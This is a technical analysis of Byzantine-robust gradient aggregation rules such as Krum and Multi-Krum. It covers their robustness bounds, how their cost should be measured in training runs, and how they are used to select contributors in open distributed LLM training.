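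Any of these selection rules handles crude outliers better than the plain average, in which 20 per cent of the vectors are malicious and can be arbitrarily large. In the worst case, the malicious share of Krum's output is 3.6 times that of Multi-Krum with m = 18. A single malicious worker can make up 100 per cent of Krum's output, but at most 5.6 per cent of an average of 18 gradients. Baruch and colleagues explain the better performance of a trimmed mean in their experiments by the same kind of dilution. If 24 per cent of workers shift their parameters by the same amount, a plain average passes on 24 per cent of that shift, while Krum passes on all of it whenever it selects one of those workers.

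When the malicious vectors resemble honest ones, the average share of malicious gradients is the same for every rule, but the share varies differently from step to step. Krum's update contains no malicious gradient in 80 per cent of steps. Multi-Krum with m = 18 excludes all five malicious workers in only 190 of the 480,700 possible selections, or 0.04 per cent. Counting the steps that include at least one malicious gradient would therefore make Multi-Krum look much worse than Krum, even though each malicious gradient has only one eighteenth of the weight in Multi-Krum's update.

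Published inclusion rates can also mislead, because their denominator varies. In the Multi-Krum runs of Subramanian and colleagues, the clients sent 300 malicious updates over 100 rounds. The server accepted 62 of them with the baseline attack and 175, or 58.3 per cent, with the optimised one. These counts don't give the malicious share of the average, which also depends on m, the number of updates the server keeps each round. With the optimised attack, that share is 35 per cent if m = n − f − 2 = 5 and 25 per cent if m = n − f = 7, compared with 30 per cent under random selection.

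### Why the rate does not measure harm

Krum could choose a malicious worker's gradient at every step without any harm to training. If the worker sent the average of the 20 honest gradients each time, Krum's squared error would fall from V to 0.05V, and training would go faster than with no malicious worker. An attacker has no reason to do this, but a faulty worker or an inept attacker might help by accident. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a mildly wrong direction can sometimes speed up learning by moving the parameters out of a poor local minimum.

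A small error can still do harm if it always points the same way. Suppose the malicious vector is offset from g in the same direction at every step, at a squared distance of 0.1V. At each step it is more accurate than an honest gradient, but the offset is a bias, so it does not average out over many steps as noise does. The harm therefore depends on the error's direction and persistence as well as its size, which the guarantee limits only loosely.

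A model can be compromised even if the server rarely selects a malicious update. In the Krum runs of Subramanian and colleagues, the backdoor worked on more than 90 per cent of trigger images in 63 rounds, over twice the number of rounds in which the server selected a malicious update, because the model kept the behaviour between selections. An attacker who wants to maintain a backdoor needs to be selected only often enough to renew it before honest updates remove it.

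Malicious workers can influence training even if Krum never selects their gradients, because their vectors count as neighbours in the honest workers' scores. They can make Krum select an honest worker with unusual data more often by sending vectors close to that worker's. The model would then be biased toward that worker's data, even though every update came from an honest worker.

### What to record beside the rate

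An experiment with known attackers should record which worker's gradient is selected at every step. A total count cannot show whether malicious selections were clustered or came late in training, when the gradient is small and a given error matters more. The experiment should also record the selected gradient's distance from the honest average and its inner product with that average, to show whether a malicious selection moved the model in a harmful direction. Backdoor attacks need a separate measure of the attacker's success, since accuracy on ordinary data may barely change.

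If the server samples its workers, the number of malicious participants also has to be logged at each step. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a robustness condition applies to a round's participants, not to the whole population. A round can be unsafe because too many participants are malicious or because too few workers take part. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are malicious and the server samples 25 at random. The expected number of malicious participants is five, but about 38 per cent of rounds have six or more, and a guarantee for f = 5 does not cover those rounds.

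For Multi-Krum, the record should include the share of malicious gradients and the share of honest gradients that the server accepted. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) reports the average of each for the defences it compares. Together with m, these shares show how much of each update came from attackers and how many honest gradients the server discarded.

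A test at fixed parameters estimates the rate more precisely than a training run of the same length, because fresh batches make the rounds independent. With 200 rounds, the margin of error for a rate near 20 per cent is about 5.5 percentage points. Repeating the test with the same workers behaving honestly provides the baseline. Measuring the rate for attacks that adapt from one round to the next still requires a full training run.

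A deployed server does not know which workers are malicious, so it cannot calculate a selection rate, but it can log the winner's identity and all the scores. In the running example, a vector at the true gradient would score 18V while the honest workers score about 35V, which is far outside their normal variation. An unusually low score is only a reason to investigate, since an honest worker with a larger batch also scores low. The absence of low scores does not rule out an attack, because a malicious vector at a squared distance of 0.99V from the true gradient wins nearly every step with a score only half a per cent below the others.

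## Bounding the error under attack against the honest average

A malicious gradient that Krum selects may be harmless or ruinous, so a guarantee has to limit how far the output can be from what the honest workers would have produced together. The older of the two kinds of guarantee compares Krum's average output with the true gradient g, and the newer compares any rule's output with the honest average.

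### Krum's original condition

Blanchard and colleagues guarantee that Krum works only while the true gradient is longer than a certain multiple of one worker's noise:

The condition is ‖g‖ > η(n, f)·√V, where η² = 2·(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)).

When this holds, Krum is "(α, f)-Byzantine resilient", with sin α = η√V/‖g‖. This means that the inner product of g with Krum's average output is at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², so the average update points downhill. The output's moments, up to the fourth, also stay within a fixed multiple of those of an honest gradient.

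For n = 25 and f = 5, the fraction is (90 + 475)/13 = 43.5, so η² is 127 and η is about 11.3. With V = 1, the gradient must be longer than 11.3, but the running example used lengths of 1, 0.2 and 0.02. Increasing the batch size divides V by the same factor, so a batch of more than 127 times the noise scale would meet the condition. At a noise scale of 800, that is about 101,500 examples per worker instead of 32.

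The condition becomes harder to meet as the system grows. With one worker in five malicious, η is 11.3 for 25 workers, 36 for 100 and 330 for 1,000. It grows even with f = 0, where η = √(2n), which is 7.1 for 25 workers and 45 for 1,000. This growth can't reflect Krum's real behaviour, because adding honest workers doesn't make a single honest gradient noisier. It comes from the last step of Krum's proof, which treats every gradient that could be selected as certain to be selected.

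Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, call this the variance-to-norm condition and stress that it is sufficient but not necessary. They list the constant that replaces η for other rules. In the running example it is 4.5 for the coordinate-wise median and 0.71 for minimum-diameter averaging, the rule introduced above as Brute. Bulyan and Krum have the same constant, 11.3, although Bulyan's error without an attack is about a seventh of Krum's, so the constants depend as much on the proofs as on the rules.

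The condition must also fail near a minimum, where the gradient shrinks to zero but the sampling noise usually does not. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy it everywhere if workers add Gaussian noise to protect their data. They therefore require it only where the gradient is longer than some threshold, and guarantee progress only down to that threshold. Blanchard and colleagues likewise claim only that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η√V.

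### The robustness coefficient

The newer guarantee makes no assumption about g or about probability. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|)·Σ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the group and the sum runs over its members. The right-hand side is κ times the group's spread. Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which this is true. It is written ρ below, because κ already stands for the smoothness of the loss.

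In the seven-vector example, the honest workers A to E have a spread of 28/5 = 5.6. The squared distance from Krum's output to their average is 2, so the ratio of squared distance to spread is about 0.36. Because the server can't tell which five workers are honest, the definition covers every group of five. For B, C, D, Y and Z, the ratio is 0.38. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all groups of five and all possible positions of the seven vectors.

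No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with the arrangement described earlier, in which 20 workers send 0, five send 1, and the server has to output 0 in case the five are malicious. If the honest workers are instead the five sending 1 and 15 of those sending 0, their average is 0.25 and their spread is 0.1875, so the ratio of squared error to spread is 0.0625/0.1875 = 0.33. The f/(n − f) = 0.25 from Chen and colleagues is lower because it applies when all 25 workers are honest.

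### Krum's coefficient

The upper bound for Krum has a short proof. It applies to the version that scores each vector by its n − f nearest points, itself included.

1. As in the proof by Chen and colleagues, the winner's total score is at most twice the sum of the honest workers' squared distances from their own average.
2. The winner's neighbourhood and the honest group each contain n − f of the n vectors, so they share at least n − 2f.
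3. For each shared vector xᵢ, the squared distance from the winner to the honest average is at most 2‖winner − xᵢ‖² + 2‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖².
4. Adding this up over the shared vectors and using step 1 gives (n − 2f)·‖winner − x̄_S‖² ≤ 2·(2 + 1)·(n − f)·spread.

The coefficient is therefore at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 8 in the running example. Bareilles and colleagues replace the two factors of 2 in step 3 with 1 + a and 1 + 1/a. The best choice, a = 1/√2, lowers the constant 6 to (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83 and the bound in the example to about 7.8.

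They also give an example that sets a lower limit on Krum's coefficient. In it, 12 workers send 1 and 13 send 0, and the honest group consists of the 12 workers sending 1 and eight of those sending 0. Krum outputs 0, because each 0 matches 12 other vectors and each 1 matches only 11. The honest average is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.36. The spread is 0.24, so the ratio is 0.36/0.24 = 1.5. Krum's coefficient is therefore between 1.5 and 7.8.

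With 100 workers and f = 10, the lower bound for any rule drops from 0.33 to 0.125, but Krum's range only falls to between 1.2 and 6.6. As f/n goes to zero, the lower bound for any rule also goes to zero, while Krum's approaches 1. Allouah and colleagues explain why using honest gradients split evenly between −1 and +1, as in the earlier counterexample. Krum's squared error and the spread are then both 1, and a single malicious worker only breaks the tie.

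The ratio is also close to 1 on a step with no attack, because the spread is the average squared distance between an honest gradient and the honest average, and in a million dimensions those distances are nearly equal.

### Multi-Krum's coefficient

For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, Bareilles and colleagues prove an upper bound of

((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · ((√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√(n − f) + f/(n − f))²,

which is 4.4 for 25 workers and f = 5. (Their Theorem 1, which states the bound for general m, is printed with the inequality reversed. The text introduces it as an upper bound, and the proof ends with the correct sign.) For the lower limit, suppose that 15 honest workers send 0, five honest workers send −1, and five malicious workers send a number just under 1. The malicious five are slightly nearer to the zeros than the honest five are, so Multi-Krum keeps them and drops the honest five. Its output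 is 0.25, the honest average is −0.25 and the spread is 0.1875, which gives a ratio of 4f/(n − 2f) = 1.33.

The upper bound is too high. At f = 0, Multi-Krum with m = n − f is plain averaging, so its coefficient is 0, but the formula gives 1. The excess comes from how the proof treats the honest gradients that the server keeps. The proof allows all their deviations from the honest average to point the same way, although the deviations of the whole honest group must sum to zero.

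A small repair, which is not in the paper, takes the cancellation into account. Suppose that u of the m = n − f gradients kept are malicious. The server has then dropped exactly u honest gradients, and the deviations of the m − u honest gradients it kept add up to minus the deviations of the u it dropped. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to both groups shows that the squared length of this sum is at most (m − u)·u times the spread, where the published proof has (m − u)·m. With the rest of the proof unchanged, the result for n > 3f is

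ρ ≤ (f/(n − 2f)) · (√2 + (n − 2f)/(n − f) + √(f/(n − f)))².

This is zero at f = 0. The squared bracket is at most 7.1, so Multi-Krum's coefficient is always between 4 and 7.1 times the floor and falls in proportion to it.

| Robustness coefficient | n = 25, f = 0 | n = 25, f = 5 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | 0 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f, lower limit | 0 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
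| Multi-Krum, m = n − f, repaired upper bound | 0 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f, published upper bound | 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Krum, lower limit | 0.92 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Krum, upper bound | 5.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

With 100 workers and f = 10, Multi-Krum's coefficient is at most 0.87 and Krum's is at least 1.2, so Multi-Krum is more robust in this sense. The published bounds overlap, so they can't establish this. With 25 workers and f = 5, even the repaired bound doesn't show which rule is more robust.

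Keeping fewer gradients forfeits much of this. In the example with 12 ones and 13 zeros, Multi-Krum with m of 13 or less averages nothing but zeros, so its coefficient is at least 1.5, like Krum's. The published upper bound for 25 workers is no better than Krum's until m reaches 13. For m = 18, the example with values of −1, 0 and nearly 1 gives a lower limit of 0.93, and the repaired proof gives an upper bound of 2.9. (The general formula in the paper's appendix gives only 0.75 for the lower limit, because of a slip in the algebra. At m = 20 it also disagrees with the paper's own 1.33.)

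### No error when f is zero

Karimireddy and colleagues define a robust rule as one whose expected squared error against the honest average is at most cδD. Here c is some constant, δ is the share of malicious workers, and the expected squared distance between any two honest gradients is at most D. With no malicious workers (f = 0), the bound is zero, so the rule must return the honest average exactly.

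Only a rule that is given δ can meet this requirement for every set of vectors. With 20 zeros and five ones, for example, the correct output is 0 if the five ones are malicious and 0.2 if none are. The requirement must therefore apply to the rule with f set to its true value. Krum fails because it still outputs a single gradient when f = 0. Multi-Krum with m = n − f meets the requirement. The common choice m = n − f − 2 narrowly fails, because with f = 0 it drops two of the 25 gradients and has a coefficient of 2/23, or 0.087.

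### Two claims to the first proof

The 2026 result of Bareilles and colleagues is the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in terms of the robustness coefficient, which doesn't require honest gradients to be independent and identically distributed or the true gradient to be long enough. They describe it as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but their abstract goes too far in adding that no theoretical guarantees existed before. Earlier work had addressed (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, which makes both assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof in 2017 for the version that runs Krum repeatedly and left the one-pass version as an open problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues gave a proof for the one-pass version in 2019.

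A bound on the coefficient is also the stronger result, because it implies the downhill part of the older guarantee. The expected spread of 20 honest gradients is 0.95V. With a coefficient of at most 7.8, the root-mean-square distance from Krum's output to the honest average is at most √(7.8 × 0.95V) = 2.7√V, and the honest average is 0.22√V from g. The length of Krum's bias is therefore at most 2.9√V, and the average update points downhill whenever ‖g‖ exceeds that bound. The older guarantee required ‖g‖ to exceed 11.3√V. At a noise scale of 800, the required batch falls from 101,500 to about 6,900. For a fixed f/n, the new constant doesn't grow with n, which answers Blanchard and colleagues' open question of whether η could be made smaller.

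### Total variance and the worst direction

With Gaussian noise and no attack, the coordinate-wise median of 25 gradients has an error of only about 0.06V, against V for Krum. The coefficients alone don't show this difference. They make the median look about as bad as Krum, since Allouah and colleagues' upper bound for the median is 7.1. Judged the same way, Multi-Krum with m = 20 seems hardly safer than Krum in the running example, with a lower limit of 1.33 against 1.5.

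The coefficient gives this impression because it divides by the total variance, summed over all directions, and takes the worst case over every possible arrangement. The worst cases above all put the whole spread in one direction. With isotropic noise in a million dimensions, each direction has only a millionth of V, and the worst attack on Krum can be calculated directly.

1. An honest worker's score is about 18 × 2V = 36V, and attackers can't raise it.
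2. Five malicious workers do best by sending the same vector M. Four of M's 18 neighbours are then at distance zero, and the other 14 are honest.
3. M wins if its squared distances to its 14 nearest honest gradients add up to less than 36V, or 2.57V each.
4. Those 14 gradients are on average at squared distance 0.93V from their own mean, so M can be at a squared distance of up to 1.64V from that mean.
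5. If M is offset in the most harmful direction, its squared distance from the honest average is about 2.0V.

Multi-Krum with m = 20 selects the same five vectors but gives each a weight of only one twentieth. These vectors and the exclusion of five honest gradients move the output by a squared distance of at most 0.21V. Krum's worst error here is about ten times Multi-Krum's, a difference that the coefficients don't reflect.

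Like the forged vectors that motivated Bulyan, M is more than 1,000 standard deviations out along one direction. Krum can't detect this, but a rule that checked each direction separately could.

A server can examine every group of 20 vectors, find the group whose variance in its worst direction is smallest, and output that group's average. If the honest group's worst-direction variance is λ, the chosen group's is at most λ. The two groups share at least 15 vectors. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the average of the shared vectors is within a squared distance of λ·f/(n − 2f) = λ/3 of each group's average. The two groups' averages are therefore at most 2√(λ/3) apart, so their squared distance is at most 4λ/3.

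Twenty gradients can differ from their average in only 19 directions. Isotropic noise divides the spread of 0.95V almost equally among them, so λ is about 0.05V and the squared distance is at most 0.067V, whatever the attackers send. If the noise lies mostly in one direction, λ is close to the total variance and most of the advantage disappears. The search is feasible with 25 workers, because there are only 53,130 groups and each group's λ can be computed from the 300 pairwise distances. Larger systems have too many groups to search, which is also a problem for Brute. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the faster methods from high-dimensional statistics take time quadratic in the number of parameters.

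### How many steps the best methods need

The error in one step doesn't determine how long training must take, because a server can use information it gathers about each worker over many steps. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dan Alistarh, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Jerry Li, 2018) studies this for convex losses and workers with the same data. Shi and colleagues report that, for the method in that paper, the number of steps due to noise is proportional to V·(δ² + 1/n). No method can do better when the loss is strongly convex, and the 2018 method matches this limit up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how unevenly the loss is curved.

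In the running example, δ² and 1/n are both 0.04. Tolerating five malicious workers therefore doubles the noise part compared with averaging 25 honest gradients, while keeping one honest gradient multiplies it by 25. Robustness therefore does not require most of Krum's loss. Beyond 25 workers, δ² is the larger term, so adding workers reduces the noise part only slightly if the malicious share stays at 20 per cent.

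The δ² depends on assuming that the stochastic gradients are bounded, as Karimireddy and colleagues explain. If every honest vector has length at most r, the server can shorten anything longer to r and then average, so the malicious workers shift the result by at most about δr, a squared shift of about δ²r². If only the variance of the noise is bounded, a few honest gradients may be very large, and no rule can guarantee a squared error below the order of δV. The method Karimireddy and colleagues propose, which uses momentum at the workers, therefore has δ + 1/n in place of δ² + 1/n.

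Shi and colleagues instead ask how many steps are necessary when only the rule's robustness coefficient is known and the rule is otherwise as bad as possible. The coefficient then replaces δ², and 1/(n − f) replaces 1/n.

| What limits training | Factor multiplying V | n = 25, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 honest gradients | 1/(n − f) | 0.05 |
| Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, bounded gradients | δ² + 1/n | 0.08 |
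| Karimireddy and colleagues, bounded variance | δ + 1/n | 0.24 |
| Shi and colleagues, coefficient at the floor | f/(n − 2f) + 1/(n − f) | 0.38 |
| One honest gradient | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shi and colleagues, coefficient of 1.5 | 1.5 + 1/(n − f) | 1.55 |

Every row except the first and fifth omits constants, which can be very large. For the clipping rule that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, the proven value of c is 4,000, and the proof holds only when at most 10 per cent of workers are malicious. The table therefore indicates how the error grows with n and δ, but it does not predict the error for 25 workers.

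When workers have different data, part of the error never goes away. Let G² be the spread of the honest workers' exact gradients. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a robust rule reaches a squared gradient of at most 4ρG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps. With the upper bounds above, the permanent part of this bound is 31G² for Krum and 9.5G² for Multi-Krum with m = 20. Shi and colleagues prove that some rules with a given coefficient ρ leave an error of order ρG², which better optimisation alone can't remove.

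### Rules without memory

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan process each step's gradients without using those from earlier steps, and this alone prevents them from reaching the optimum on some problems. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method whose result doesn't change when the gradients are shuffled among the workers at each step. No matter how many steps it runs, such a method's loss on some strongly convex problem stays above the minimum by at least the order of δV/μ, where μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards.

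Two situations that look alike to such a server illustrate the difficulty. In the first, all 25 workers are honest, and each sends the number c with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is then 0.1c and V is 0.09c². In the second, 20 honest workers always send 0, so the true gradient is 0, and five malicious workers imitate the first situation. At each step they draw a number from the distribution of how many workers send c in the first situation, and that many of them send c.

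The imitation succeeds whenever the number drawn is five or less, which is 97 per cent of the time. If the loss is quadratic and the server can't distinguish the two situations, its parameters end up in the same place in both. The expected squared gradient at that place must be at least (0.05c)², or 0.028V, in one of them. Records of which worker sent each value would soon show that every c comes from the same five workers.

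The remaining 3 per cent of steps show why the theorem requires many malicious workers. For a run of t steps, there must be at least 4(1 + log t) of them, so with five the theorem formally covers only the first step. A run of 1,000 steps would require 32 malicious workers, or 160 workers in total if 20 per cent are malicious. The theorem also assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout. If attackers could take over different workers at every step, records of past behaviour would be useless, and the lower bound would apply to every method.

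## Measuring the cost in training runs

Most published training results for selecting rules give accuracy after a fixed number of steps, often only under attack. By that measure, a rule that needs ten times as many steps as averaging can look almost as good. Measuring the slowdown requires more baselines than most papers include.

### A fair test

A test of Krum needs three baselines: a single honest worker, the honest average, and the plain average of everything the server receives. For a rule that keeps m gradients, m honest workers replace the single one. The experimenter draws them at random at every step, because with a fixed group the model would train only on that group's data. This baseline averages as many gradients as the rule does, but without comparing them first. If the two need the same number of steps, the rule's entire slowdown comes from keeping only m gradients. If the rule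 needs more, the additional steps come from which gradients it keeps.

The table gives the number of steps the noise-scale formula predicts for the running example, with 32 examples per worker, a noise scale of 800 and S_min = 1,000. The predictions assume that every gradient kept comes from an honest worker.

| Run | Gradients averaged | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| One random honest worker | 1 | 26,000 |
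| Krum | 1 | 26,000 |
| 18 random honest workers | 18 | 2,389 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 18 | 18 | 2,389 |
| Honest average, five workers malicious | 20 | 2,250 |
| Plain average, no attack | 25 | 2,000 |

1. Declare f = 5 in every run, whether five workers attack or none do. A server that sets f to the true number of attackers has information it would not have in practice.
2. Give every run with 25 workers the same total number of examples, including those behind discarded gradients. Krum's 26,000 steps use 20.8 million. A rule that needs larger batches then gets fewer steps. The random-worker baselines get the same number of steps as the rule.
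3. Tune the learning rate separately for each run. Krum's best value should be 11.6 times lower than the honest average's, so the search has to cover a wide range. Seven values, each double the one before, span a factor of 64. Tune without an attack and keep the result under attack, because an operator does not know which situation applies.
4. Run everything without an attack, then with crude outliers, then with an attack designed for the rule. Krum almost never selects crude outliers, so its gap to the honest average in those runs comes from the honest gradients it discards.
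5. Repeat each run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.
6. Record the loss throughout. Find the step at which the honest average reached the loss where Krum's run ended, and divide Krum's total steps by it.

A learning rate that decays over the run complicates step 6, because the loss partway through a run with averaging is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. The experimenter then has to train again with the honest average on schedules of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the full length, until a run ends near Krum's loss. These extra runs together take fewer steps than one full run.

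Evaluating Krum may also require many seeds. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a mean result of 23.81 for Krum, with a standard deviation of 10.01, and the figures are identical under three attacks. For a given seed, Krum tended to select the same client whatever the attacker sent, so the result depended on which client that was. With this much variation, it takes about 18 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean.

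### The 2017 tests of Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) describe the experiments from the original Krum paper in *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application first filed in November 2017. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to recognise spam, using spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. Each of the 20 workers used 3 examples per step. Without malicious workers, averaging converged faster than Krum. When a third of the workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200, averaging failed and Krum trained as it had before. The theory predicts this result for Krum, since it updates the model with one honest gradient in both cases.

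Blanchard and colleagues then varied the batch size on spambase and MNIST and recorded the error at step 500. In this test, 45 per cent of the workers calculated an accurate gradient, reversed it and made it much longer. If there were again 20 workers, nine were malicious, one more than Krum's condition n ≥ 2f + 3 allows. With 20 examples per worker, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without an attack. They concluded that a slightly larger batch significantly reduces Krum's overhead.

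The test does not account for the extra examples that the larger batch uses. Raising the batch size from 3 to 20 over the same 500 steps multiplies the number of examples by 6.7. For the same total number of examples, Krum's 500 steps at a batch size of 20 should be compared with 3,333 steps of averaging at a batch size of 3.

Krum and averaging can have similar error at step 500 even if averaging got there much sooner. The smallest critical batch size that McCandlish and colleagues measured on any task was about 20. At a noise scale of 20 and with 20 workers, Krum would need 5.8 times as many steps as averaging with batches of 3 per worker, and 1.9 times as many with batches of 20. With batches of 20, averaging would have reached Krum's step-500 error by about step 260. If the error hardly changed after that, the two rules would have nearly the same error at step 500.

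Multi-Krum did much better. With m = n − f and a third of the workers sending random vectors, it was as efficient on spambase as averaging without an attack. With 20 workers it kept 13 or 14 gradients, so noise could slow it by a factor of at most 1.5, and by about 1.1 at a noise scale of 20. For both rules, training a convolutional network on MNIST gave results similar to those on spambase.

Without an attack, averaging and Multi-Krum were the fastest on spambase and Krum was among the slowest. A hybrid that averages all the gradients with probability 1/t at step t, and otherwise runs Krum, fell between them. The hybrid averages only about seven times in 500 steps, so lower noise probably explains little of its lead over Krum, and the lead may be due to chance.

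### The reviewers' objections

Two of the three NIPS 2017 reviewers of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues commented on Krum's performance without an attack. One asked how large the difference in error could become and whether it had a limit. Later theory limits the slowdown from noise to a factor of n, but gives no limit for the extra steps that bias can cause.

Another reviewer voted against the paper, writing that without failures Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" and shows its worth only when a third of the workers are malicious. The experiment tested only 0 and 33 per cent malicious workers, so it could not establish that threshold, and even one malicious worker can control an average completely. The objection is stronger for milder faults, which may do little harm to an average.

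The same reviewer objected that spambase and MNIST, with its 60,000 images, are small enough for one ordinary workstation. This matters more for Krum than for most distributed methods, because someone with one trusted machine can get updates about as precise as Krum's without any other workers.

The remaining reviewer found the batch size of 3 arbitrary and asked for results closer to convergence. The reviewer calculated that 500 steps, even with batches of 100, use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. That count is right for Krum, which learns from one worker per step. With 20 workers, averaging would learn from a million examples, or almost 17 passes. At step 500, Krum is therefore at a much earlier stage of training than averaging.

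This reviewer also objected that m = n − f assumes the number of attackers is known, and asked for a curve showing the effect of other values of m. Krum itself needs f to calculate its scores, so Multi-Krum uses no extra information. But setting f to the true number of attackers is unfair. If Blanchard and colleagues did that in the comparison without attackers, then f was 0 and Multi-Krum was identical to averaging, so its equal speed there doesn't show how much selecting gradients slows training.

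### Larger tests in 2019

Damaskinos and colleagues timed AggregaThor by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They report that training took 19 per cent longer with Multi-Krum and 43 per cent longer with Bulyan than with TensorFlow's averaging. Part of that delay comes from AggregaThor itself, which was 7 per cent slower than TensorFlow when both used averaging. Compared with averaging in AggregaThor, Multi-Krum took 11 per cent longer and Bulyan 34 per cent longer.

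A gap this small is plausible for Multi-Krum. It kept 13 of 19 gradients, so the added noise could slow training by a factor of at most 1.46. With 250 examples per worker, it averaged over 3,250 examples per step, compared with 4,750 for plain averaging. At a noise scale of 1,000, Multi-Krum would need only 8 per cent more steps than plain averaging.

With the batch size reduced to 20, Multi-Krum and Bulyan still reached the final accuracy of averaging, but the coordinate-wise median did not. The median's bias is a more likely explanation than noise alone. For Gaussian noise, the median of 19 gradients is still about as precise as an average of 12. The bias, however, is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so it would be about 12 times larger with batches of 20 than with batches of 250.

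Damaskinos and colleagues also tested an attack in which one worker sent corrupted data. TensorFlow's averaging diverged, while AggregaThor converged much as averaging did without an attack. All these runs started from the same learning rate of 0.001, so they do not show how fast each rule could converge with a learning rate tuned for it.

In their multi-Bulyan tests, El-Mhamdi and colleagues record only the highest accuracy reached in a run. This is enough to detect a lasting loss of accuracy, but not to test the predicted slowdown factor of 1.92 for 25 workers and f = 5.

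### Krum against Multi-Krum since 2025

Bareilles and colleagues cite three comparisons from 2025, along with the 2017 paper, as evidence that Multi-Krum beats Krum in robustness and speed. They add that several papers no longer test Krum. These comparisons support choosing Multi-Krum, but a lead over Krum under attack does not isolate the benefit of the lower noise from averaging, because keeping more gradients also dilutes any malicious gradient and can reduce bias.

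Comparing Krum with Multi-Krum isolates the cost of keeping only one update when the malicious updates are so crude that neither rule keeps them. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, ran such tests with 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, on MNIST and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. Their Multi-Krum averages the update Krum selects and the 51 closest to it. When the attackers send huge random vectors, these 52 are exactly the honest updates, so Multi-Krum returns the honest average, although Yang and Imam do not describe it that way.

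When every client had similar data, Krum was slightly less accurate and stable than Multi-Krum on the tweets, and it was the weakest of the Krum-type rules on MNIST. The gap widened when the clients' data differed. All these results come from 200 rounds of training in which each client made five passes through its own data before sending an update.

In one of Yang and Imam's tests, plain averaging still worked while all the Krum-type selection rules failed. The 48 malicious clients trained on MNIST images with swapped labels, and the data varied from client to client. Yang and Imam suggest that honest updates already varied so much that the swapped labels added little variation, while Krum could select a malicious update as typical. Plain averaging gave the honest clients 52 per cent of the weight in every round, whereas Krum gave them none whenever it chose a malicious update.

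In other recent tests, the cause of an accuracy gap is harder to identify. *FORTA* (2025) compares the original Krum with a modified version on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30 users, 10 of them malicious, and 8 updates kept per round. The modified version was more accurate, but the attackers also corrupted the distances that Krum uses to choose updates, so the original's lower accuracy cannot be attributed to lost averaging.

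*LiBRA* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered test images ("clean accuracy") of 77 to 78 per cent for Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and about 81 per cent for a variant, Multi-Krum-Lite. The attack success rates reported alongside these figures show that attackers took part in the training. One selecting rule can therefore be several points less accurate than another, but the figures don't measure how much accuracy either loses relative to the honest average.

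### Open training runs for language models

Some current language-model projects let anyone with suitable hardware join, so they have to decide whose work to use. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that scores participants and pays them accordingly. It measures how much a worker's update lowers the loss on a small sample of data. Because these measurements are noisy, Gauntlet combines them into a rating that carries over from round to round. It also checks whether workers trained on their assigned data, to catch those who copy others.

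In a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Gauntlet averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring workers and gave all others a weight of zero. It is therefore a selecting rule, but it chooses workers by their measured effect on the loss and their past performance instead of by distance.

After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 per cent on three standard benchmarks. A model trained centrally with AdamW, a variant of Adam, scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. This comparison does not measure the cost of leaving workers out, because the central run also used 15 workers. The participants may also have processed more data. Lidin and colleagues estimate that they processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion in the central run. They did test one safeguard in a simulation without attackers. Scaling every contribution to the same length had no effect on convergence.

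*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, Gauntlet took the average of at most 20 updates. On average, 24.4 workers were active and the system used the updates of 16.9 of them, or 69 per cent. The organisers kept more workers active than they needed so that a replacement was ready when one dropped out.

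If the excluded workers' updates had all been as good as the others', using only 16.9 of the 24.4 active workers would slow training by a factor of at most 1.44. A rough estimate of the actual slowdown is smaller. Each worker processed about 393,000 tokens per local step, so the selected workers processed 6.6 million in total, and all the active workers would have processed 9.6 million. The scaling law of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 10.5 million tokens for a run of this length. With these values, the formula for S predicts that training needs 23 per cent more steps than it would with all the active workers.

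This estimate treats the 30 local steps between exchanges as if the workers had averaged after each one. It also counts every excluded update as useful, although some failed the validity checks or looked like copies. The true loss of statistical efficiency could therefore be close to zero.

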